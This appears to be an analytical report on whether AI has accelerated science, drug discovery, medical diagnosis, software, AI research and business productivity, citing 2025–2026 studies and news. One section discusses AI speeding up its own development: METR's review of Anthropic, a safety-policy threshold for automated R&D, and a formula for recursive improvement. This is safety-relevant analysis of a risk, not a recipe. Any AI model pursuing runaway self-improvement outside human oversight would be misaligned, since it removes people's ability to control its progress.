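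The hypothesis was less new than it looked. The team had already reported in 2023 that this DNA uses virus tails, and the system had access to that paper. Penadés said that all the pieces of the hypothesis had been published and that the system had put them together. The co-scientist also suggested drugs for liver scarring, but one outside specialist dismissed them as already well known for that purpose. It did better with a type of leukaemia, for which it suggested, among others, an experimental compound called KIRA6. The compound slowed the growth of cancer cells in a dish, and Google says there was no earlier laboratory evidence for using it against that cancer.

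The team spent much of its time on experiments, and Penadés could recognise the right hypothesis only because he had done them. AI therefore did not do ten years' work in two days.

### GPT-5 in an automated laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried to speed up the experiments too. They chose cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without living cells. Researchers break open bacteria, then mix the extract with DNA for the protein they want and chemicals that supply energy and building materials. The ingredients affect one another, so a good recipe is hard to find. In Smith, Wong and colleagues' *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, GPT-5 searched for the recipe that would make a green-glowing protein at the lowest cost per gram.

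GPT-5 designed plates with 384 tiny wells, which held 78 recipes in four copies each, plus controls. A program rejected any design the laboratory couldn't carry out. Robots then mixed the ingredients, usually kept them at 30°C for 20 hours and measured the glow, which shows how much protein has formed. GPT-5 received the yields in a data file, analysed them, noted unexpected results and designed the next plates.

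It designed the first round without seeing any earlier results. In six months, it completed six rounds, covering 29,527 recipes on 480 plates. Only two plates had serious design faults. In one, a unit-conversion error left only two sugars in each well. The cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the best published recipe, by Olsen and colleagues, which cost $698. It also yielded 27% more protein per litre.

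The project used GPT-5 throughout, so a newer model can't explain why the recipes kept improving. This fits the forecast's claim about framing and feedback. But after the third round, Ginkgo's staff also changed the DNA and prepared the lysate better. For the fourth, they gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools, more detailed measurements and Olsen and colleagues' paper. Results jumped, but so much changed at once that nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

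GPT-5 wasn't responsible for the whole 40% either. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the old recipe's cost. The laboratory's standard procedure fixed both at lower amounts than Olsen and colleagues had used, and GPT-5 chose what went into about half of each well. The new recipe costs roughly $1,280 per litre, down from $1,676, and the published figures imply that about four-fifths of this saving came from using less lysate and DNA. GPT-5 still had to find a mixture that made more protein from less of them, although the better lysate may have helped.

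The quick test was also an imperfect check on how well a recipe worked. The $422 result came from small tubes that people filled by hand. In the automated plates, where less oxygen probably reaches the liquid, the same recipe yielded only about a tenth as much, and other recipes did better. When the team used one of its best recipes to make 12 other proteins, it detected nine, but only six were plentiful enough to show up in a standard laboratory test.

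OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that repeating experiments is the bottleneck in much of life science and that automated laboratories can remove it. The automated laboratory in this study ran many experiments, but a reaction took about a day and a round took a month on average, partly because staff had to order new ingredients and fix solutions that the robots couldn't dispense accurately. The cycle did get faster, with the last three rounds taking two months in total. A model that designed plates more quickly would probably have saved very little of the remaining time.

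### Rentosertib: seven years to the final trial

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which the lungs gradually scar for no known reason. Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the protein the drug blocks, TNIK, and to design the molecule.

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target and the molecule | 2019 to February 2021 | About 18 months |
| Further laboratory tests, then healthy volunteers | February 2021 to April 2023 | Just over 2 years |
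| Phase 2a, a small trial in patients | April 2023 to November 2024 | About 1½ years |
| From those results to the first Phase 3 dose | November 2024 to September 2026 | Almost 2 years |
| Phase 3 and approval | September 2026 to 2029 or 2030 | 3 to 4 years, if all goes well |

The estimate in the last row comes from Zuojun Xu, the trial's lead investigator. Insilico Medicine (2026) published it when the first patient received the drug on 9 September. If the estimate is right, rentosertib will have taken ten or eleven years from start to approval. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says the company can get from nothing to a drug candidate in nine to 18 months, but that afterwards "you’re moving with the speed of traffic" (Clinical Research News, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, 2026).

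Suppose that finding the target and molecule would have taken four years without AI. AI then shortened that stage by more than 60%, but it shortened the whole process by only about a fifth, from about 13 years to ten and a half.

The Phase 2a results were promising. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. But the trial had only 71 patients in four groups, so a few unusual patients could have changed the averages a lot. The final trial will follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks and measure how much lung capacity they lose, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*.

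Faster computers don't shorten those 52 weeks. Celea Therapeutics is testing a modified version of an existing drug for the same disease. Its trial also treats patients for 52 weeks, and the company expects the first results in the second half of 2029. Insilico did save time by skipping a larger Phase 2 trial in China, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported, but companies that don't use AI can take that risk too.

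AI might help more by choosing better targets than by choosing them faster. Most drugs that enter trials fail. If AI-designed drugs failed less often, more treatments would reach patients even if each still took ten years. Xu says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before, so the trial will be a real test of an AI-chosen target. But one drug can't establish a success rate.

### Diagnosing simulated patients

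Software for doctors can be tested without a year of treatment, and its scores have risen quickly. In October 2026 the journal Science published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. It starts with the patient's main complaint, then asks questions and orders tests before making a diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36.1% for general doctors with reference materials. On 325 more typical emergency cases it scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

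Microsoft also ran the models without the harness, so the study helps separate the models' contribution from the harness's. The figures below are for the very hard cases and come from UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* and Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*.

| Model | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | Almost 69% |
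| GPT-5 | 78.9% | About 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | Almost 87% |

Without the harness, even the weakest of these models beat the doctors, so most of the advantage over doctors came from the models. But GPT-5.5 did worse than the older GPT-5 without the harness and better with it, so anyone who tested only the bare models would have picked the wrong one. With GPT-5, the harness also cut the estimated cost of a case from about $8,400 to about $5,400. The harness made almost no difference on the emergency cases.

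None of this shows that patients would do better. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) explains that the study used written records instead of real patients, and that another AI agent looked up the answers in them. A real patient may forget a symptom or misunderstand the question. The study also didn't compare the system with the specialists or teams who would normally handle the hard cases.

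A correct diagnosis also helps only if it changes the patient's care. Suppose AI correctly diagnoses ten more patients in every hundred. Doctors might have corrected five of those diagnoses at the next visit anyway, and earlier treatment might help only two of the other five patients. Accuracy would rise by ten percentage points, but only two in every hundred patients would be healthier.

Costs may not fall in practice either. Microsoft estimated that MAI-DxO's tests cost between a third and a half as much as the doctors' choices. But *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) found that, across 200 cases, language models recommended tests and referrals that cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. One likely reason for the difference is that MAI-DxO takes the price of each test into account.

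In April 2026, a team from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model the records of real emergency patients, with only the information their doctors had at the time. The model outperformed two experienced physicians. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, said such a model might be ready for use, but that how to introduce it so that care improves was an open question (KIOS, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors*, 2026).

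### Trials with real patients

The most direct test so far took place in 16 Kenyan clinics run by Penda Health. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and see patients on their own, typed their notes as usual. For half of the officers, OpenAI's GPT-4o checked the notes and showed a green, yellow or red light. OpenAI reported that an earlier study at Penda had found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with this tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, tested whether patients got better.

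In one trial, researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an AI tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. But the two groups had very different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another supplied 90 and 585. After adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore neither showed a benefit nor ruled one out. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in failures, but that figure applies only to the adjusted odds.

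The tool clearly improved the notes. Reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinical officer had AI help. The tool cost four cents per patient and didn't lengthen the typical 11-minute visit. But the researchers found no improvement in how officers prescribed antibiotics or treated high blood pressure.

Some of the benefit probably never reached patients because clinical officers often didn't fully follow the advice. Reviewers checked 1,000 of the red warnings and considered about 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. A better model wouldn't necessarily change that, but a clearer warning might.

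Trials take a very long time to detect effects on rare outcomes. One officer told WEMU that a warning led her to listen to a baby's heart and find a probable defect she would have missed. Such a case matters enormously to the family, but it barely changes an average across thousands of people with colds and fevers. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. At the speed of the Kenyan trial, enrolling them would take more than three years, and by then nobody would be using the same model. GPT-4o was already about two years old when the Kenyan trial's results came out.

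Breast-cancer screening has produced stronger evidence. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, AI scored the scans of half the women for cancer risk, from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Two radiologists read every scan for the other half. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers (cancers found between screenings) per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

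That is about 82 women compared with 93, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was no worse, and it wasn't, with far fewer scans needing a second reading. The AI had one narrow task in a programme that already invited the women, stored the images and treated those with cancer. Even so, the researchers had to wait two years after the screenings for the missed cancers to appear.

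Google's conversational system, AMIE, is at an earlier stage. It questioned 98 patients in Boston before their appointments, while a doctor watched every conversation. The doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, but they flagged one invented statement and clarified medical points in five cases. In 56% of cases, AMIE's first suggestion was the diagnosis that the patient's doctor eventually chose, and in 90% that diagnosis was among its first seven suggestions, according to Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026). The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved anyone's health. Because a doctor watched every conversation, it also couldn't show that AMIE saves doctors time.

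Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which consenting patients use its system alongside their normal care. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, expects feedback loops to improve medical AI the way they improved programming tools. That seems realistic for mistakes a doctor notices at once, such as a missing allergy in a summary. But a missed cancer may take two years to show up, so a company can't learn from it as quickly as the makers of Cursor can learn from a rejected code suggestion.

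### Is science as a whole speeding up?

In a January 2026 Nature analysis of 41.3 million papers, Hao, Xu and colleagues found that researchers who used AI methods published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But research using AI covered an almost 5% narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged less with one another's work. One explanation is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so it draws researchers to the same established questions.

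Ambitious, well-funded scientists may adopt new methods first, so the threefold difference can't be attributed to AI alone. The analysis also covers decades of older machine learning, most of it unlike today's agents.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of language models in a December 2025 study in Science. They tracked researchers who posted preprints, which are papers shared before peer review, and looked for signs of AI in the wording. After researchers seemed to start using AI, their output rose by between about a third and 60%, depending on the website where they posted. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published later in a journal, but among papers written with AI, they were less likely to be. Editors can no longer use polished writing as a rough sign of careful work.

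Researchers know much less about whether AI leads to more discoveries. A widely quoted 2024 paper reported that AI had helped scientists at a large company find 44% more new materials. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the paper's author had been a doctoral student, said it had no confidence in the data and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

Publication counts are a poor measure of these gains, because they rise whenever papers get easier to write. Insilico has published papers on rentosertib's discovery, its Phase 2a trial and its possible effects on ageing, but doctors still can't prescribe the drug. A count also gives the Kenyan trial, which had thousands of patients and a disappointing main result, the same weight as a preprint someone wrote with AI in a weekend.

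## What has happened in software and AI research?

AI has greatly increased the amount of code that some programmers produce, but there is much less evidence that the software is better. Researchers have struggled to measure the gain in trials, partly because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because its researchers use AI. In software security, AI finds flaws much faster than people can check and repair them.

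### Why software should change first

Programs are text, which is what language models produce. Programmers can often test a change in seconds. AI developers also write software themselves, so they notice at once when a coding tool keeps failing and can fix both the tool and the model behind it. An insurance claims handler whose AI tool keeps failing depends on someone passing the complaint on to the vendor.

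These advantages help mainly with writing the code, which is only about a third of the work by Narayanan's rule of thumb. Even so, software has fewer obstacles than medicine or insurance, so slow transfer here would be evidence against the forecast.

### Trials with programmers

The best-known trial found that AI slowed software developers down. In early 2025, METR's Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers, who worked on their usual open-source projects, Fortune reports. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

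Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with it.

The tools have changed so much that this result is now out of date. But the developers' mistake is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

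| Developers | Tools | Time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten who returned | Late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | Late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the newer results rules out a slowdown, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it.

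This can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on seven of them and eight hours on each of the other three, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 69. If she keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving is 10% instead of 31%.

Some participants also left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI. If those were the slow tasks, dropping them made work without AI look faster than it was. Others ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task took.

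METR called its data very weak evidence of how much AI's benefit had grown, and began redesigning the study. The data are still the best trial evidence from 2026, although the study tested tools from late 2025. They also can't be used to separate the effect of better models from that of better harnesses, because developers had changed both since the first trial.

Surveys give much higher figures. In early 2026, technical workers told METR that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable, according to *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* (VibecodedThis). Some may be right, but the developers in the first trial were also confident that AI had helped.

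### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

METR has also tried to measure the effect of AI on a whole company's research. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 people and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was an index Anthropic uses to combine benchmark scores. The table gives the range of estimates, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

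| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 is plausible) |

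The figure of 1.4 is consistent with a much smaller change. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at ordinary work.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration. It is much less certain about AI's share, and thinks other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures and credited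 models trained to reason before answering, an advance in the models themselves.

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, those using its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and individual speedups don't measure how much faster the company works. Both figures could still be right. If AI made just over half of the research process 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would be twice as fast.

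### What Anthropic withheld

The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of progress in training methods, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

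Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That motive is reasonable, but everyone else has to rely on METR's judgement. METR deserves more trust here than Anthropic would on its own, because it criticised the company openly and noted that it could lose future access by doing so.

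Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI development. For the threshold to be met, the company must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two, and AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. Doubling each researcher's productivity is not enough, because models wouldn't necessarily improve twice as fast.

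On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety document that put its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the first is about the company's research and the second is about a single model. But Anthropic didn't disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

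The acceleration of AI R&D may have crossed the threshold earlier. Anthropic's August risk report put it below a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned against that view. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the November assessment and thought the threshold had already been crossed.

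### When better use produces better models

The forecast attributes more of the gains to better use of AI than to better models, but in AI research, better use also leads to better models. Suppose an Anthropic engineer improves the harness that runs the company's experiments, and the next model is ready in January instead of June. An insurer that switches to this model settles more claims correctly. Any test at the insurer will count this as a gain from a better model, although it came early because the engineer had used the old model better.

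A sensible rule is to classify an improvement by what changed at each organization. This one counts as a better model for the insurer, which changed nothing else, and as a better harness for Anthropic. By that rule, METR's findings are evidence of fast transfer inside one AI company, but they also mean that customers elsewhere will get more of their gains from better models. Everyone would get new capabilities earlier, whether or not anyone else put them to use any faster.

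Whether the loop keeps getting faster depends on two quantities. Suppose each new generation of models makes research *r* times as fast, while the following generation takes *d* times as much research to build. Then:

time to the next generation = time to the last one × *d*/*r*

If the last generation took 12 months, with *r* at 1.5 and *d* at 1.2, the next one takes 9.6 months and the one after that 7.7. If *d* is 2 instead, the next one takes 16 months, so progress slows even though AI is helping more than before. In a July note published by METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a paper on whether such feedback could sustain itself.

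METR's visit to Anthropic was inconclusive. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times as more data came in. People still direct the work with help from AI, which can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in AI that improves AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making this the company's core business plan.

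### AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into a system or damage it. After someone finds one, people still have to confirm that it is real, write a repair (a patch), release it and get users to install it.

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model so they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and lists many of them in a public ledger. Patrick Garrity reviewed the ledger for the security firm VulnCheck in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The table combines his figures with those in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

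| Status on 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Listed, but duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Listed, but not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added about 215 findings a day, while the ledger gained about one fix every four days. At that rate of fixing, a model that found flaws twice as fast would only add to the backlog of unfixed flaws.

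The ledger makes the repair rate look somewhat worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 patched flaws, including those whose maintainers never answered the report. That is about one for every eight flaws reported, instead of one in 23. Many entries were also less than two months old, so maintainers had had little time to fix them. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and ended its review by advertising its products. Even by the higher count, most of the reported flaws have no known patch.

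Checking is a large part of the problem. By October, Anthropic's scans of open-source software had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws, but the company had reviewed only about 6,000. It sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, leaving them to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck counted as published, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were still awaiting a decision.

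From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic reasons that another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so keeping quiet offers less protection. The change gives maintainers less time to design patches, although some had asked Anthropic months earlier to slow down because they needed more, according to a passage reproduced on longform.social. Anthropic will still agree on a manageable rate with a project before sending it a large batch, and will include a patch where it can.

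Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in October, compared with 999 in September and 180 a year earlier, according to Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025's annual total* (2026). It credits language models for the number of discoveries. Microsoft owns the code, employs the people who repair it and decides when to release an update, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. This comparison supports the forecast's view that the organisation around a model matters a lot. But Microsoft's total counts only repairs, so it doesn't show how many flaws remain.

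The fixes then create work for Microsoft's customers. An insurer's technology staff, for example, can install them as a package, but first they may have to check that the update won't break the claims system and decide which machines to update first. Security experts warned that updates this large put extra strain on such teams, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft has begun testing a way of grouping related flaws into "risk cohorts" to help customers decide which are urgent.

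### More software, or better software?

Programmers at the leading companies are producing more code. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared programs as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that, under standard economic assumptions, this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

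Amdahl's law helps explain the gap between eight and two. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as choosing experiments, and every project needs a fixed amount of each. If AI made coding instant, they could complete twice as many projects. So if they now produce eight times as much code, each project must contain at least four times as much as before. The extra code might be useful tests, or it might add very little.

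A commenter on Kwa's post described a similar pattern in product development. The commenter's team can now test more ideas more cheaply, but finds good ones about as often as before. Failing quickly saves money, but it doesn't give customers many more useful products.

Spending on AI is an even poorer measure of output. Amazon closed an internal leaderboard of AI use after employees gamed it, and Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* reports that both companies found that using more tokens didn't mean getting more done.

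Quality is harder to measure than speed. Some developers in METR's second trial said that the code they wrote with AI differed in quality from the code they wrote without it, or that they wrote different amounts of documentation and tests. Completion times don't capture these differences. If a programmer finishes in half the time but leaves out the tests, a colleague may lose a day later as a result. Adding good tests also improves the software, even if the programmer finishes no sooner.

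The clearest evidence of better software comes from security, where each genuine patch removes a known flaw, but even there the benefit to users is uncertain. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it traced to Anthropic. Perhaps the patches came in time, or perhaps few attackers would have used those flaws anyway. Programmers may also be adding new flaws as they write more code, and a count of patches can't show whether they are adding them faster than others remove old ones.

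## Has adoption by business turned into output and profit?

AI saves many workers time, but most businesses can't yet show that it has raised their output or profit. In a large international survey, nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity. The share of companies that credit AI with any profit has not risen in a year. Firms gain less than the time saved on individual tasks would suggest, because AI affects only part of the work and companies often don't use the freed time to earn or save money.

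### Access, use, time and profit

Suppose an insurer buys an AI system for all 200 of its claims handlers, but only 80 use it every week. If the system cuts the time those 80 need to write a letter from 20 minutes to ten, output still rises only if they then settle more claims or settle them better. For profit to rise, the insurer must earn or save more from the system than it costs.

Separate surveys cover AI use, time saved and profit. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracks access and use among American employees. The US Census Bureau asks businesses about their use of AI, and IBTimes UK reports the latest results in *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) asked 20,275 American workers about time saved. The main source on profit is a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey, which Tinkoff,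 Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) describe in *The state of AI in 2026*.

| Measure | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Their organisation has integrated AI tools to improve its practices (Gallup, August 2026) | 49% of US employees |
| Regular use | They use AI at work a few times a week or more (Gallup, August 2026) | 32% of US employees |
| Regular use | The business used AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks (Census Bureau, October 2026) | 24.2% of US businesses |
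| Time saved | They use AI at least monthly and it saves them an hour a week or more (Lazer and colleagues, summer 2026) | 33% of US workers |
| Profit | AI has contributed something to their organisation's operating profit (Tinkoff and colleagues, May–June 2026) | 37% of respondents |

The share of companies that report profiting from AI in one survey can exceed the share that report using it in another, because the surveys cover different businesses. Almost nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations that use AI regularly, and over a third of those are at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. The Census Bureau counts a shop with two employees the same as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the bureau's data from last winter, found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees.

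The Census Bureau has also changed its question twice in a year. Until November 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that about 12% of the largest companies answered yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30% answered yes to the new one by February. A company that used AI only to draft emails could now say yes, so that jump is not evidence of growth. The later rise, to 40.7% in October, is real growth in yes answers because the question stayed the same.

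On 19 October, the bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for AI. The share of businesses answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while the share answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. The fall is not evidence that adoption has stalled, because so many respondents were confused.

Businesses have adopted AI about as quickly as they expected to. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that actual use matched those plans by the end of June. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of businesses last winter and spring expected to be using AI within six months. By mid-October 24.6% were, which is at most slightly ahead of plan.

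### What studies of real workplaces found

The best-known evidence of large gains comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 support agents at a software company that gave them an AI assistant at different times. During live chats, the assistant suggested replies that agents could send, edit or ignore. The study compared agents who had just received the assistant with agents who were still waiting, so anything that affected everyone in the same month, such as a faulty product update, would not distort the result.

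Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained most. The most experienced became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

This setting was about as favourable as a company could hope for, because the agents spent most of their day on the task the assistant helped with and the company already recorded how each chat ended. Few claims handlers have a job that simple. The assistant also predated ChatGPT, so the 15% gain is weak evidence of what today's models would add. The study measured problems resolved per hour, not profit.

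*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 Danish occupations where they looked useful, such as accounting and teaching. The study linked a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours, and it ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users said that chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time, or just over an hour in a Danish 37-hour week.

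Official records are more reliable than opinions, but these measure pay and hours, so they might not show a rise in output if employers got more work from the same people for the same wages. The surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, before most workers had agents. The study is strong evidence that chatbots did not quickly change Danish jobs, but weaker evidence about output now.

A third study, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The research teams asked chief executives, finance chiefs and senior finance managers the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over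 the past three years. Executives who regularly used AI themselves did so for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

An October revision of the study covers nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries. 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026*, a Bulgarian news report, says that AI use had risen to 78% of firms. The executives estimated that AI had added only about 0.2% a year to productivity.

Executives expect larger effects soon. In the earlier version, they predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. So almost half of the expected gain in output per worker would come from employing fewer people. Even if they are right, 1.4% over three years is a small gain for a technology whose test scores have exceeded so many forecasts.

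Another survey, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, covered nearly 750 American executives and found productivity gains, with the largest in finance and highly skilled services. Both results can be true. If one firm in ten gained 2% a year and the others gained nothing, nine in ten executives would report no effect, but the average gain would still be 0.2% a year. The American study also measures productivity by revenue. An insurer that uses AI to win customers from a rival looks more productive by that measure, even if the two insurers together produce no more than before.

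### How an hour saved can vanish

A large gain on one task can become a small gain for the firm through multiplication alone:

gain for the firm = share of staff who use AI × share of their time on suitable tasks × time saved on those tasks × share of saved time put to good use

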